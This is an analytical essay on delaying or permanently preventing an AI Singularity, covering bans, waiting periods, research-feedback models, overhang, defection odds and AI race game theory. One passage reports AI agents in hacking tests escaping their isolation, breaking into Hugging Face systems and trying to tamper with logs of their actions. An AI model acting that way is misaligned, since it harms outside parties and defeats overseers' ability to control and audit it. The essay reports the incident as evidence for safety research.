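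The evidence so far does not show whether the hazard from holdouts would stay constant, rise or fall to zero, so it does not justify concluding that a Singularity is certain. The argument for inevitability is only as strong as the case that some hazard will always remain. If there is a 30% chance that restraint would reduce the hazard to zero and a 70% chance that it would stay at 2% a year forever, there is a 30% chance that the Singularity never comes.

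### How a delay could become permanent

A delay lowers the hazard for a time, and what people do in that time can change the hazard afterwards. If a limit holds the hazard at 2% a year for ten years, the chance that the Singularity has not happened by the end is 82%. If the limit then lapses and the hazard returns to 20%, the pause has only delayed the median date by nine years. If governments instead spend the decade building an inspection system, and the hazard then falls by a fifth every year, starting from 2%, the chance that the Singularity never comes is about 74%. The first ten years are identical in both cases, so nobody could tell during the pause which one they were in.

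Lifland would pause AI R&D as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. He wants a longer and safer transition, but the same diplomacy could in principle lead to an agreement that its members kept renewing.

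A delay might also last until safe methods exist. Developers could then lift the restraint and build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But if people stayed in control throughout and could still foresee roughly where progress was heading, the delay might have foreclosed the Singularity.

Vinge doubted this was possible. He thought physical confinement was impractical because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out. He also thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. His point about competition is a useful test for any safety method that researchers discover during a pause. If the method makes AI much slower or more expensive, careful developers will adopt it but holdouts won't, and their AI will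 be as hazardous as before.

### Why many advocates want only a delay

Most prominent calls for restraint have an end date or a condition for ending. A draft bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes two of them. A 2023 open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A 2025 statement, which the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. Anthropic wants only the option to "slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, Quartz (2026) reported in June.

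Advocates of delay often expect great benefits from AI. Amodei believes that it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. On that view, even a delay would let people die who could have been cured, and foreclosure would mean giving up the cures for good. He wants to pace development so that work on preventing the risks can keep up, and he expects that progress "will still seem fast".

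But postponing a danger doesn't necessarily reduce it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the same formula as above, with an existential catastrophe in place of the Singularity. It treats technological development as a series of risky experiments, each with its own chance of disaster. If that chance doesn't depend on when the experiment takes place, delaying the experiment leaves the probability of disaster unchanged, but never running it reduces that probability. If building superintelligence were such an experiment, foreclosure would reduce the risk, while delay would only provide some extra years beforehand, which people alive today might well value.

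Advocates of delay therefore need a further premise, that the risk will be lower if the experiment happens later. Amodei argues in his November essay that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can examine them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. If he is right, extra time is valuable to the extent that people use it for such work. Lifland agrees with this but disagrees about how much time is needed. He thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, and that the American lead over China is far too short to provide them.

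A permanent halt could itself be dangerous. In another of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models, the risk of catastrophe depends on the current level of technology. If technology stopped advancing at a level that carried any risk, people would face that risk every year, and catastrophe would be certain in the long run. They give the example of a world sent back to 1924, which would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest overall risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

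That is a good argument against stopping technology as a whole, but a weaker one against a ban on self-improving AI, since research on vaccines and clean energy could continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves note that it is often possible to speed up one technology and hold back another. Anyone using their model against the ban would have to show that controlling the other dangers requires AI more powerful than the ban allows.

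### What a permanent ban would require

Some politicians do want foreclosure. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill would also impose a delay. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, it would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had established safety rules. Developers could then resume work under those rules, but they still could not build superintelligence.

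*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, sets the threshold for superintelligence lower than the word suggests. It covers any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, according to Axios, and the company's president said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. The ban might therefore apply to a product already on the market, and the proposed agency's duties include supervising the destruction of superintelligent systems.

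People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. These penalties might bring the hazard from American developers close to zero for as long as the law stood, but a later Congress could repeal it. For developers in other countries, the bill relies on international agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls. These measures might slow foreign developers a great deal, but they would foreclose the Singularity only if they worked everywhere and indefinitely.

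According to Bostrom, preventing the Singularity permanently would require enough people to become unwilling to continue development. Their decision would have to bind every country and every underground movement, and last for tens of thousands of years through every change of government and fashion. To have an even chance of avoiding the Singularity for 10,000 years, the world would have to keep the average risk below about 0.007% a year, or one in 14,000.

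Even perfect enforcement is not enough to prevent the Singularity if it can end. Suppose a treaty stops all dangerous research while it is in force, but has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, after which the hazard returns to 20% a year. The median wait is then about 74 years. This would be an excellent result for anyone who wanted a delay, but it would not foreclose the Singularity unless the treaty grew more stable with age or governments could always replace it in time.

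A ban could last under a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain. Because it would have no rivals, it could end arms races, including a race to build self-improving AI. Developers who refused to comply would be breaking a law that it could enforce.

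A singleton could be a democratic republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, though the machine would arrive too late for this purpose. Bostrom also imagines a self-enforcing moral code whose followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people have joined and can check on one another, the rest benefit from joining too. A group of countries that sold advanced chips only to members that submitted to inspection would work similarly. It would fail against a holdout that could make its own chips.

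A singleton could do enormous harm, because the powers that would let it enforce a ban forever would also make its mistakes impossible to correct. When one country is badly governed today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can learn from better examples abroad. None of these remedies would exist under a bad singleton, because it would govern everywhere. Bostrom warns that surveillance and mind control might make such a regime permanently stable.

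Foreclosure may not need a power as broad as Bostrom's singleton, which would control taxation and the allocation of territory. A ban on self-improving AI needs an authority that can find and stop one kind of research. If that research always required huge data centres, inspectors might manage with fairly modest powers. But if progress in chips and algorithms let a small group do it in a basement, inspectors would have to watch nearly everyone. Bostrom notes that global surveillance and control of people's motives might alter the human condition as deeply as the technologies they were meant to prevent.

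A singleton might not keep the ban either. It would have no competitor to fear, so the reason Vinge gave for building superintelligence would no longer apply, but it might still want cures for disease or a longer life for its rulers. The hazard would then depend on whether one government ever lifted the ban over thousands of years.

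## How much time a limit on AI-driven research would buy

If every developer obeyed a limit on AI-driven research, the length of the delay would depend on how much AI would otherwise have sped up its own development and how much of that speedup the limit removed.

### The feedback model

Economists have a standard equation for how research turns into progress, and several of them now apply it to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as

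dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of AI technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers may duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is greater than 0 because ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

With a fixed amount of research effort, progress slows as the easy ideas run out. AI changes this because better software lets the same chips do more research. If research effort R grows in proportion to A^η, where A is software efficiency, then the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λη − β). That growth rate rises over time only if λη is greater than β. The ratio λη/β, called the returns to research effort, or r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

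Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed and no work is duplicated. If r is 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes 19% longer than the one before, so self-improvement gradually slows. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take only about nine times as long as the first. Some physical limit would stop this before then, but progress could become extremely fast.

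Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli compares a new estimate with earlier ones by Ho and Whitfill (writing for Epoch AI), Erdil and colleagues, and Davidson and Houlden. The last column of the table applies the simple calculation above to each central estimate.

| Estimate by | Field | Central r | Range | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer |
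| Tadepalli | Recent AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4% shorter |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 11% shorter |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% shorter |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% shorter |

Eth and Davidson, the latter a researcher at Forethought, give only a range, from 1 to 4.

Tadepalli's figure shows how sensitive these estimates are to their inputs. AI efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the research staff of frontier laboratories about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these growth factors, 0.92 and 0.86, gives an r of 1.07. If efficiency had grown only 2.3-fold a year, r would be below 1. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten.

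Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, draw a bolder conclusion from Ho and Whitfill's work. If AI fully automated AI research, r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 18 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. In the simple model, reaching that pace requires about seven doublings of efficiency if r is 1.9, but about 20, a millionfold improvement, if r is 1.2. Holding r steady throughout is a demanding condition, because researchers would presumably be using up their best ideas.

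Tadepalli adds a second condition for an explosion, which is that AI must take over new research tasks quickly enough. A million copies of a mediocre researcher may never have the idea that a brilliant one would. The estimated returns for this condition are much higher, at 3.45, but they are based on METR's time horizons, which measure mostly well-specified tasks, so they probably overstate AI's progress in research judgement. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs were chosen to span the published evidence.

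The model also shows how much the strictest restraint could slow progress. If developers froze the capability of the AI they used for research, and kept their staff and chips constant, research effort would stop growing. Each doubling of efficiency would then take 1.9 times as long as the last if r is 1.07, and 1.4 times as long if r is 1.89. Progress would slow even at a value of r that would otherwise produce an explosion. Real companies keep hiring and buying chips, so freezing only their AI's capability would slow them less than this.

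### Amdahl's law

Some research tasks may resist automation for a long time. Amdahl's law gives the resulting limit on speed. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their old speed, research as a whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast. Research then becomes about 3.6 times as fast. If the AI's speed doubles, the figure rises only to 4.2. Even infinitely fast AI would make research just 5 times as fast, because the people doing the other 20% would take as long as ever.

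Chan and colleagues cite an Anthropic measurement of how much of the company's R&D work AI carried out while people supervised it only in broad terms. In March 2026 the share was 1%, and by August it had reached 26%. If AI had done that 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, Anthropic's research would have been 1.35 times as fast as it would be without AI. AI also helps with much of the remaining work, so its actual contribution could be larger.

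Amdahl's law sets a strict limit because it assumes that extra work on one task can never make up for a shortage of work on another. Tadepalli's model allows some substitution. For example, a laboratory with very cheap experiments might need less human judgement about which ones to run. At the model's central setting, infinitely fast AI that could do 80% of the tasks would multiply research effort by about 62. With no substitution, the model gives the same answer as Amdahl's law, which is 5. The limit also rises whenever AI learns to do another task.

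Human bottlenecks make restraint both less necessary and less effective. In the example above, researchers who had to use an AI half as fast would slow down by only 14%, because they spend most of their time on the human part of the work.

### Whether chips are the bottleneck

Even fully automated researchers need chips to run experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so self-improvement could accelerate without more chips. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, the two are strong complements, and better AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips. They caution that their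 data on research computing and wages were limited.

The disagreement is about whether small experiments reveal what will work at full scale. Researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models, as Chan and colleagues point out, and automated researchers might get better at it. But a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Tadepalli's 49% figure doesn't resolve this because the model behind it includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power they need for experiments and training.

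This dispute affects which restraint to choose. If chips are the bottleneck, denying researchers the newest model would gain little time, since they would be waiting for experiments to finish anyway. A cap on computing power for research would gain much more time.

Training time also limits how quickly AI could improve itself. Chan and colleagues note that frontier training runs can last three months or more. At that pace, a loop that retrains a model from scratch each time can complete at most about four cycles a year, whatever the returns to research. Developers might avoid this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, but nobody knows how much improvement that method can produce.

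### The cost of a waiting period

During Anthropic's 14-day wait, capabilities researchers can't use the newest model but can still use the previous one. Suppose the old model makes research three times as fast as without AI, and the new one makes it four times as fast. In 14 days, researchers would do 42 days' worth of unaided research with the old model, instead of 56 with the new one. Making up the missing 14 days' worth with the new model would take 3.5 days, so that is how long the wait would delay the next model. A 90-day wait would delay it by 22.5 days.

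In general, a wait of w days costs

w × (1 − old speed / new speed)

days of progress. The cost depends on the gap between the two models:

| Old speed → new speed | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 3.3 | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 3 → 4 | 3.5 days | 15 days | 22.5 days |
| 3 → 6 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 3 → 30 | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |
| 1 (no AI allowed) → 4 | 10.5 days | 45 days | 67.5 days |

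The speeds of 3 and 4 are illustrative and higher than current estimates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's findings that AI currently makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the previous model had made it 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait would delay progress by about 1.6 days.

The formula assumes that the company would otherwise have put the new model to work on the day it finished training. In practice, staff need time to test a model and adapt their tools to it, so a wait that overlaps with this work delays research less. The formula also assumes that the old model is as useful during the wait as it was before. A company might have planned experiments that only the new model could run, in which case the wait would delay research more. A single wait can delay research by at most its full length, and does so only if research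 stops completely.

The formula covers a single new model, and it works only if the wait ends before the next one arrives. Suppose that each generation of models makes research a third faster than the previous generation, but that the research also gets harder, so that without a wait new models would arrive at regular intervals. A 14-day wait then has the following effect:

| Interval between models without a wait | Interval with a 14-day wait | Increase |
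|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 93.5 days | 4% |
| 30 days | 33.5 days | 12% |
| 14 days | 17.5 days | 25% |
| 7 days | 10.3 days | 47% |
| 1 day | 3.3 days | 230% |

In the last two rows, new models arrive before the wait on earlier ones has ended, so researchers fall several generations behind. When the interval would have been one day without the limit, they are using models four or five generations old. New models still arrive more often than every 14 days, but none of them helps build the next one.

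A longer wait has the same effect when development is slower. On these assumptions, the nine-month lag that Lifland and colleagues suggest would lengthen a 90-day interval to 150 days.

A wait that covers every improvement also prevents the runaway in the feedback model. When r is above 1 in that model, technology becomes infinite within a finite time because each improvement immediately speeds up the next. With a 14-day wait, today's research depends on the technology of 14 days ago, which was finite, so today's technology is finite too. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and we can't infer from the equation whether people could control it.

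### From days to months

Häggström gives a more generous estimate of the delay from the 14-day wait. He supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. If no progress happened during the waits and nothing accumulated for later use, they would add 6 × 14 = 84 days. At the speeds of 3 and 4 used above, each wait would add only 3.5 days, for a total of 21.

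Häggström chose his assumptions to favour Anthropic, and he says six generations may be a gross overestimate. He argues that even 84 days would be an inadequate response to a danger of this size, so a lower figure strengthens his objection.

Simulations give results between 21 and 84 days. Gould and Bostock added the waiting period to the AI Futures Project's model of an intelligence explosion and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. A 60-day wait can add more than 60 days because it applies to each new model, and delaying one model also delays its use in developing the next.

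Lifland reports similar figures for two earlier milestones:

| Restraint | Delay to full automation of AI R&D | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of wide distributions. The second row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. His group built the model that Gould and Bostock used, so the agreement between their estimates is not independent confirmation.

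Other restraints differ greatly in how much time they would gain. Lifland's modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, the company now spends 64% of its computing power on that research, so the cap would cut it by more than three quarters on the first day. A waiting period would restrain developers less at first and more as the self-improvement loop speeds up, so elifland and romeo would ideally combine it with a cap.

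All these estimates depend heavily on how fast AI would progress without restraint. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect AI to automate AI research in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changes one assumption in their model, which is how fast AI improves at judging whether a result that looks good on a test has real value. Researchers have to make this judgement, but it is hard to train AI to do it because nobody can quickly check its answers. If AI improves at this as fast as at other research judgements, it can automate nearly all white-collar work by June 2027. If it improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029, even without restraint.

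That 20-month difference is nearly five times the delay that Gould and Bostock calculate for a 60-day wait. Evidence about AI's research judgement could therefore change the expected date by much more than Amodei's proposal would. The proposal could still be useful, because policymakers can control a waiting period, unlike the difficulty of research.

### Overhang

The time gained by a pause may be shorter than the pause itself. While developers wait, factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas. This stock of unused chips and ideas, called an overhang, lets developers progress faster when the pause ends.

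Tadepalli cites an estimate that better software accounts for 46% of the growth in AI time horizons, and additional computing power for the rest. If developers stopped all research and training for a year while chip production continued, they would resume with a year's worth of additional chips but no new software. If they could use the chips immediately, they would recover 54% of the lost progress, and the lasting delay would be about five and a half months. The delay would be shorter if they had kept testing ideas on small models during the year.

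A waiting period creates much less overhang than a pause, because the chips stay in use and research continues with older models. A compute cap creates more overhang than a waiting period, because a company that moves its chips from research to serving customers can move them back on the day the cap ends. In the meantime, the customers' payments help it buy more chips.

Governments could also limit chip production. In the example above, freezing the stock of chips would restore the full year's delay. But it would sacrifice much more than a limit on AI-driven research alone, because the same chips are used to serve customers and run safety research.

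A pause might lead investors to limit production without being told to. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on rapidly growing investment, and that a pause would scare investors away. Restarting the process would be difficult, so the delay could outlast the pause by years. wolajacy sees this as a reason to continue development, because never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Someone who wanted a long delay could accept the same prediction as a reason to pause. But it is hard to predict whether investors would leave or buy discounted chips while waiting for the pause to end.

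Overhang also matters less if the aim is to postpone a particular danger. Suppose AI would otherwise reach a dangerous threshold in June, but a pause runs from March until the following March. Nobody could cross the threshold during the pause, so developers would cross it nine months late even if the overhang let them return to the old trend as soon as the pause ended.

The drawback is that developers would jump from below the threshold straight to the level they would otherwise have reached nine months after crossing it. People would have nine more months before the danger arose, but would lose nine months in which to get used to it. This would be worthwhile if they can prepare in advance, for example by securing computer networks or stockpiling vaccines, but not if they can learn what they need only by working with models just above the threshold. That risk is a good reason to prefer a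 gradual slowdown to a complete stop that ends on a fixed date.

### What the time is for

In September 2026, Amodei claimed that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", if developers spent the time on alignment.

He did not think so in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to make advanced AI safe would have been like learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn plenty from current models, both about building AI well and about what goes wrong.

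Amodei's main example of what goes wrong is an incident described by Chan and colleagues. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests, which each was supposed to complete in isolation. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over computers across the whole internet. If the ability to do that is the critical level, an extra year would at least double the time available.

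The incident is good evidence that today's models misbehave in ways worth studying. Amodei's claim also depends on lessons from these models holding for much more capable ones, and the evidence for that is weaker. When Claude agents found a way for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, the result didn't carry over cleanly even to that year's production models. Chan and colleagues add that recent models have become harder to oversee, which makes studying them now more urgent but also suggests that some lessons will go out of date.

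Lifland, who wants many years of slowdown, does not believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work. Neither he nor Amodei has a measurement of how much alignment work remains, so their estimates of how long it will take are judgements.

Amodei's own speed limit would also not gain a year, the shorter period he mentions. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would gain 126 days, about a third of a year, and that Anthropic's current wait would gain 37 days, about a tenth. His safety gates and a longer wait might gain more, but how much depends on standards that nobody has yet written.

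A waiting period also gives safety research a head start. Anthropic exempts safety work, so its safety researchers get the new model 14 days before their colleagues do. At a speed of 3 with the old model and 4 with the new one, they do 56 days' worth of unaided research in that time, while the same number of capabilities researchers do 42. Moving staff to safety work has a similar effect. Parekh reports that Anthropic has transferred dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. Both measures could reduce the risk even if they barely changed the date of the Singularity.

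Some precautions require work outside the laboratory, which takes time. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time. For work like this, an extra month helps about as much however capable the AI is, provided governments use the time.

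Larsen and Dean think their compute cap might gain a year, which would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over. In their view, governments should therefore use that year mainly to arrange a longer slowdown under a more durable agreement.

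## Why one unwilling developer matters

A limit on AI-driven research gains much less time if somebody who could set off the Singularity ignores it. Critics of restraint expect that somebody will. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A single developer is enough to set off the Singularity.
2. Developers differ in caution, so some will ignore a limit that others observe.
3. One developer's restraint doesn't prevent another from continuing.
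4. So the least cautious developer capable of reaching the Singularity decides when it comes.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that disputes this reasoning, summarizes the popular version as "if we don't build it, then they will". "They" usually means China, but it can also mean a rival company.

If several developers ignored a limit on AI self-improvement, the fastest of them would determine when the Singularity happened, and that need not be the most reckless one. A reckless developer with few chips might take decades longer than a more careful one.

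### The chance that somebody defects

Suppose that ten developers could reach the Singularity, and that each has a 10% chance of defecting from an agreed limit, independently of the others. The chance that all ten comply is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. So the chance that at least one defects is about 65%. With N developers who each defect with probability p, it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

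| Chance that each developer defects | 3 developers | 10 developers | 72 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 52% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 98% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | Over 99.9% |

The last column uses a count cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). In 2020, researchers found 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Several of their leaders dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects could have reached the frontier, so the column shows what would happen if the means to build AGI became common.

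The 65% figure assumes that developers decide independently, which is unrealistic. They hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and often answer to the same government. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a political crisis, and each developer defects with probability 55% in a crisis and 5% otherwise. Each developer's overall chance of defecting is still 10%, but the chance that at least one defects falls to 46%. If all ten always made the same choice, that chance would be 10%.

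The figure is higher when developers differ in caution. If one developer has a 55% chance of defecting and the other nine have 5% each, the average is still 10%, but the chance of at least one defection rises to 72%. A limit can therefore be fragile even when nearly every developer is reliable.

Developers may also defect because another developer has. This doesn't affect the chance of a first defection, but one defection could lead to several more.

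### The unilateralist's curse

A developer might defect out of greed or ambition, but one with good intentions might defect too. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members care only about the common good. Each member estimates the value of an action that any of them could take alone. If the action is harmful, most members will probably see that. But the larger the group, the more likely it is that someone overestimates the value enough to go ahead.

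In their model, each member's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and the member acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone wrongly acts about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. Nobody in the model is reckless or biased, and the average estimate would usually be close to the truth, but one positive estimate is enough for someone to act.

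One historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse depends on developers making different mistakes. If every AI company trusts the same flawed safety test, adding more companies hardly changes the risk. The danger then is that they all go ahead together, and an agreement would not help because none of them would see a need for it.

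The curse is also a problem only if the action is harmful. If self-improving AI would do more good than harm, a single determined developer keeps the others' excessive caution from blocking that good. Someone who thinks restraint is harmful can therefore accept the model and still welcome holdouts. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that mavericks have often been right, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his peers would presumably have disapproved.

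People who understand the curse can partly protect themselves from it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* criticises the common belief that the curse affects every group of agents, since agents who know they are fallible will act more conservatively. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each member should ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. On their assumptions, a member of a group of four should act only if they estimate the action's value at above 1, rather than above 0. In the example, this higher threshold would reduce the chance of a harmful action from 50% to about 9%.

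The members could also vote, or let one person decide for everyone. Even letting the tallest member decide would bring the chance back down to 16%. But all these remedies require every member to take part, and critics of restraint are worried about a developer that wouldn't defer to a vote of its competitors.

### Why careful developers may race

The unilateralist's curse assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it. AI developers rarely see their work that way, because whoever builds the most powerful system first may gain great wealth or military power. A developer who would prefer that nobody build it may still want to build it before a rival does.

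The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced this choice. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with triggering Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

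Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of such a race. It has the following parts:

- **Capability.** Each of n teams has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
- **Safety.** Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **Winning.** Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
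- **Disaster.** The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- **Enmity.** A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If the enmity e is 0, it doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Every team then has the same chance of winning, 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. But if it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

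s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. The table applies their formulas with µ set to 2, so the largest possible difference in capability is worth twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

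| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each team has less chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

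Enmity between teams always adds to the danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams. But sharing discoveries also helps weaker teams catch up.

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, because a team that knows it has a close rival has a reason to cut corners. But if enmity is low and taking risks gains a lot of speed, the risk can be lower when teams know every team's capability than when each knows only its own. With two teams, µ at 0.5 and enmity at 0.2, the risk is 35% when both know everything and 72% when each knows only its own capability. The model therefore doesn't show that openness between AI companies is always dangerous. It also covers only information about capability, and it has no agreements, so it doesn't show how a report that a rival is keeping to one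 would affect the risk.

All the teams in this model have the same attitude to disaster, and they cut safety anyway. This strengthens the critics' case in one respect, because a race could make developers careless even if none were careless at the start. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this.

But we can't use the model to predict whether developers would agree to stop, since every team in it has to race and chooses only how carefully to do it. The model also fixes how much speed a team gives up for a given amount of safety. A race would do less damage if precautions took little time or customers preferred safer products.

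### Two games that look alike

Two developers who both want restraint might still race, for either of two different reasons. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) represents the usual case for racing with the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher is better.

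| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if B restrains itself, and 2 instead of 0 if B races, so A races in either case. B reasons the same way, so each ends up with 2 when each could have had 3 if both had restrained themselves.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that these are the wrong payoffs. They make a mutual race worse because it raises the risk of losing control of AI and of nuclear war. They reduce the reward for racing alone because a lead in AI may not let its owner dominate everyone else, particularly if rivals can steal the technology or sabotage it. And they raise the value of mutual restraint because cooperation would bring further benefits. The result is an assurance game, also known as a trust dilemma or stag hunt:

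| Assurance game | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

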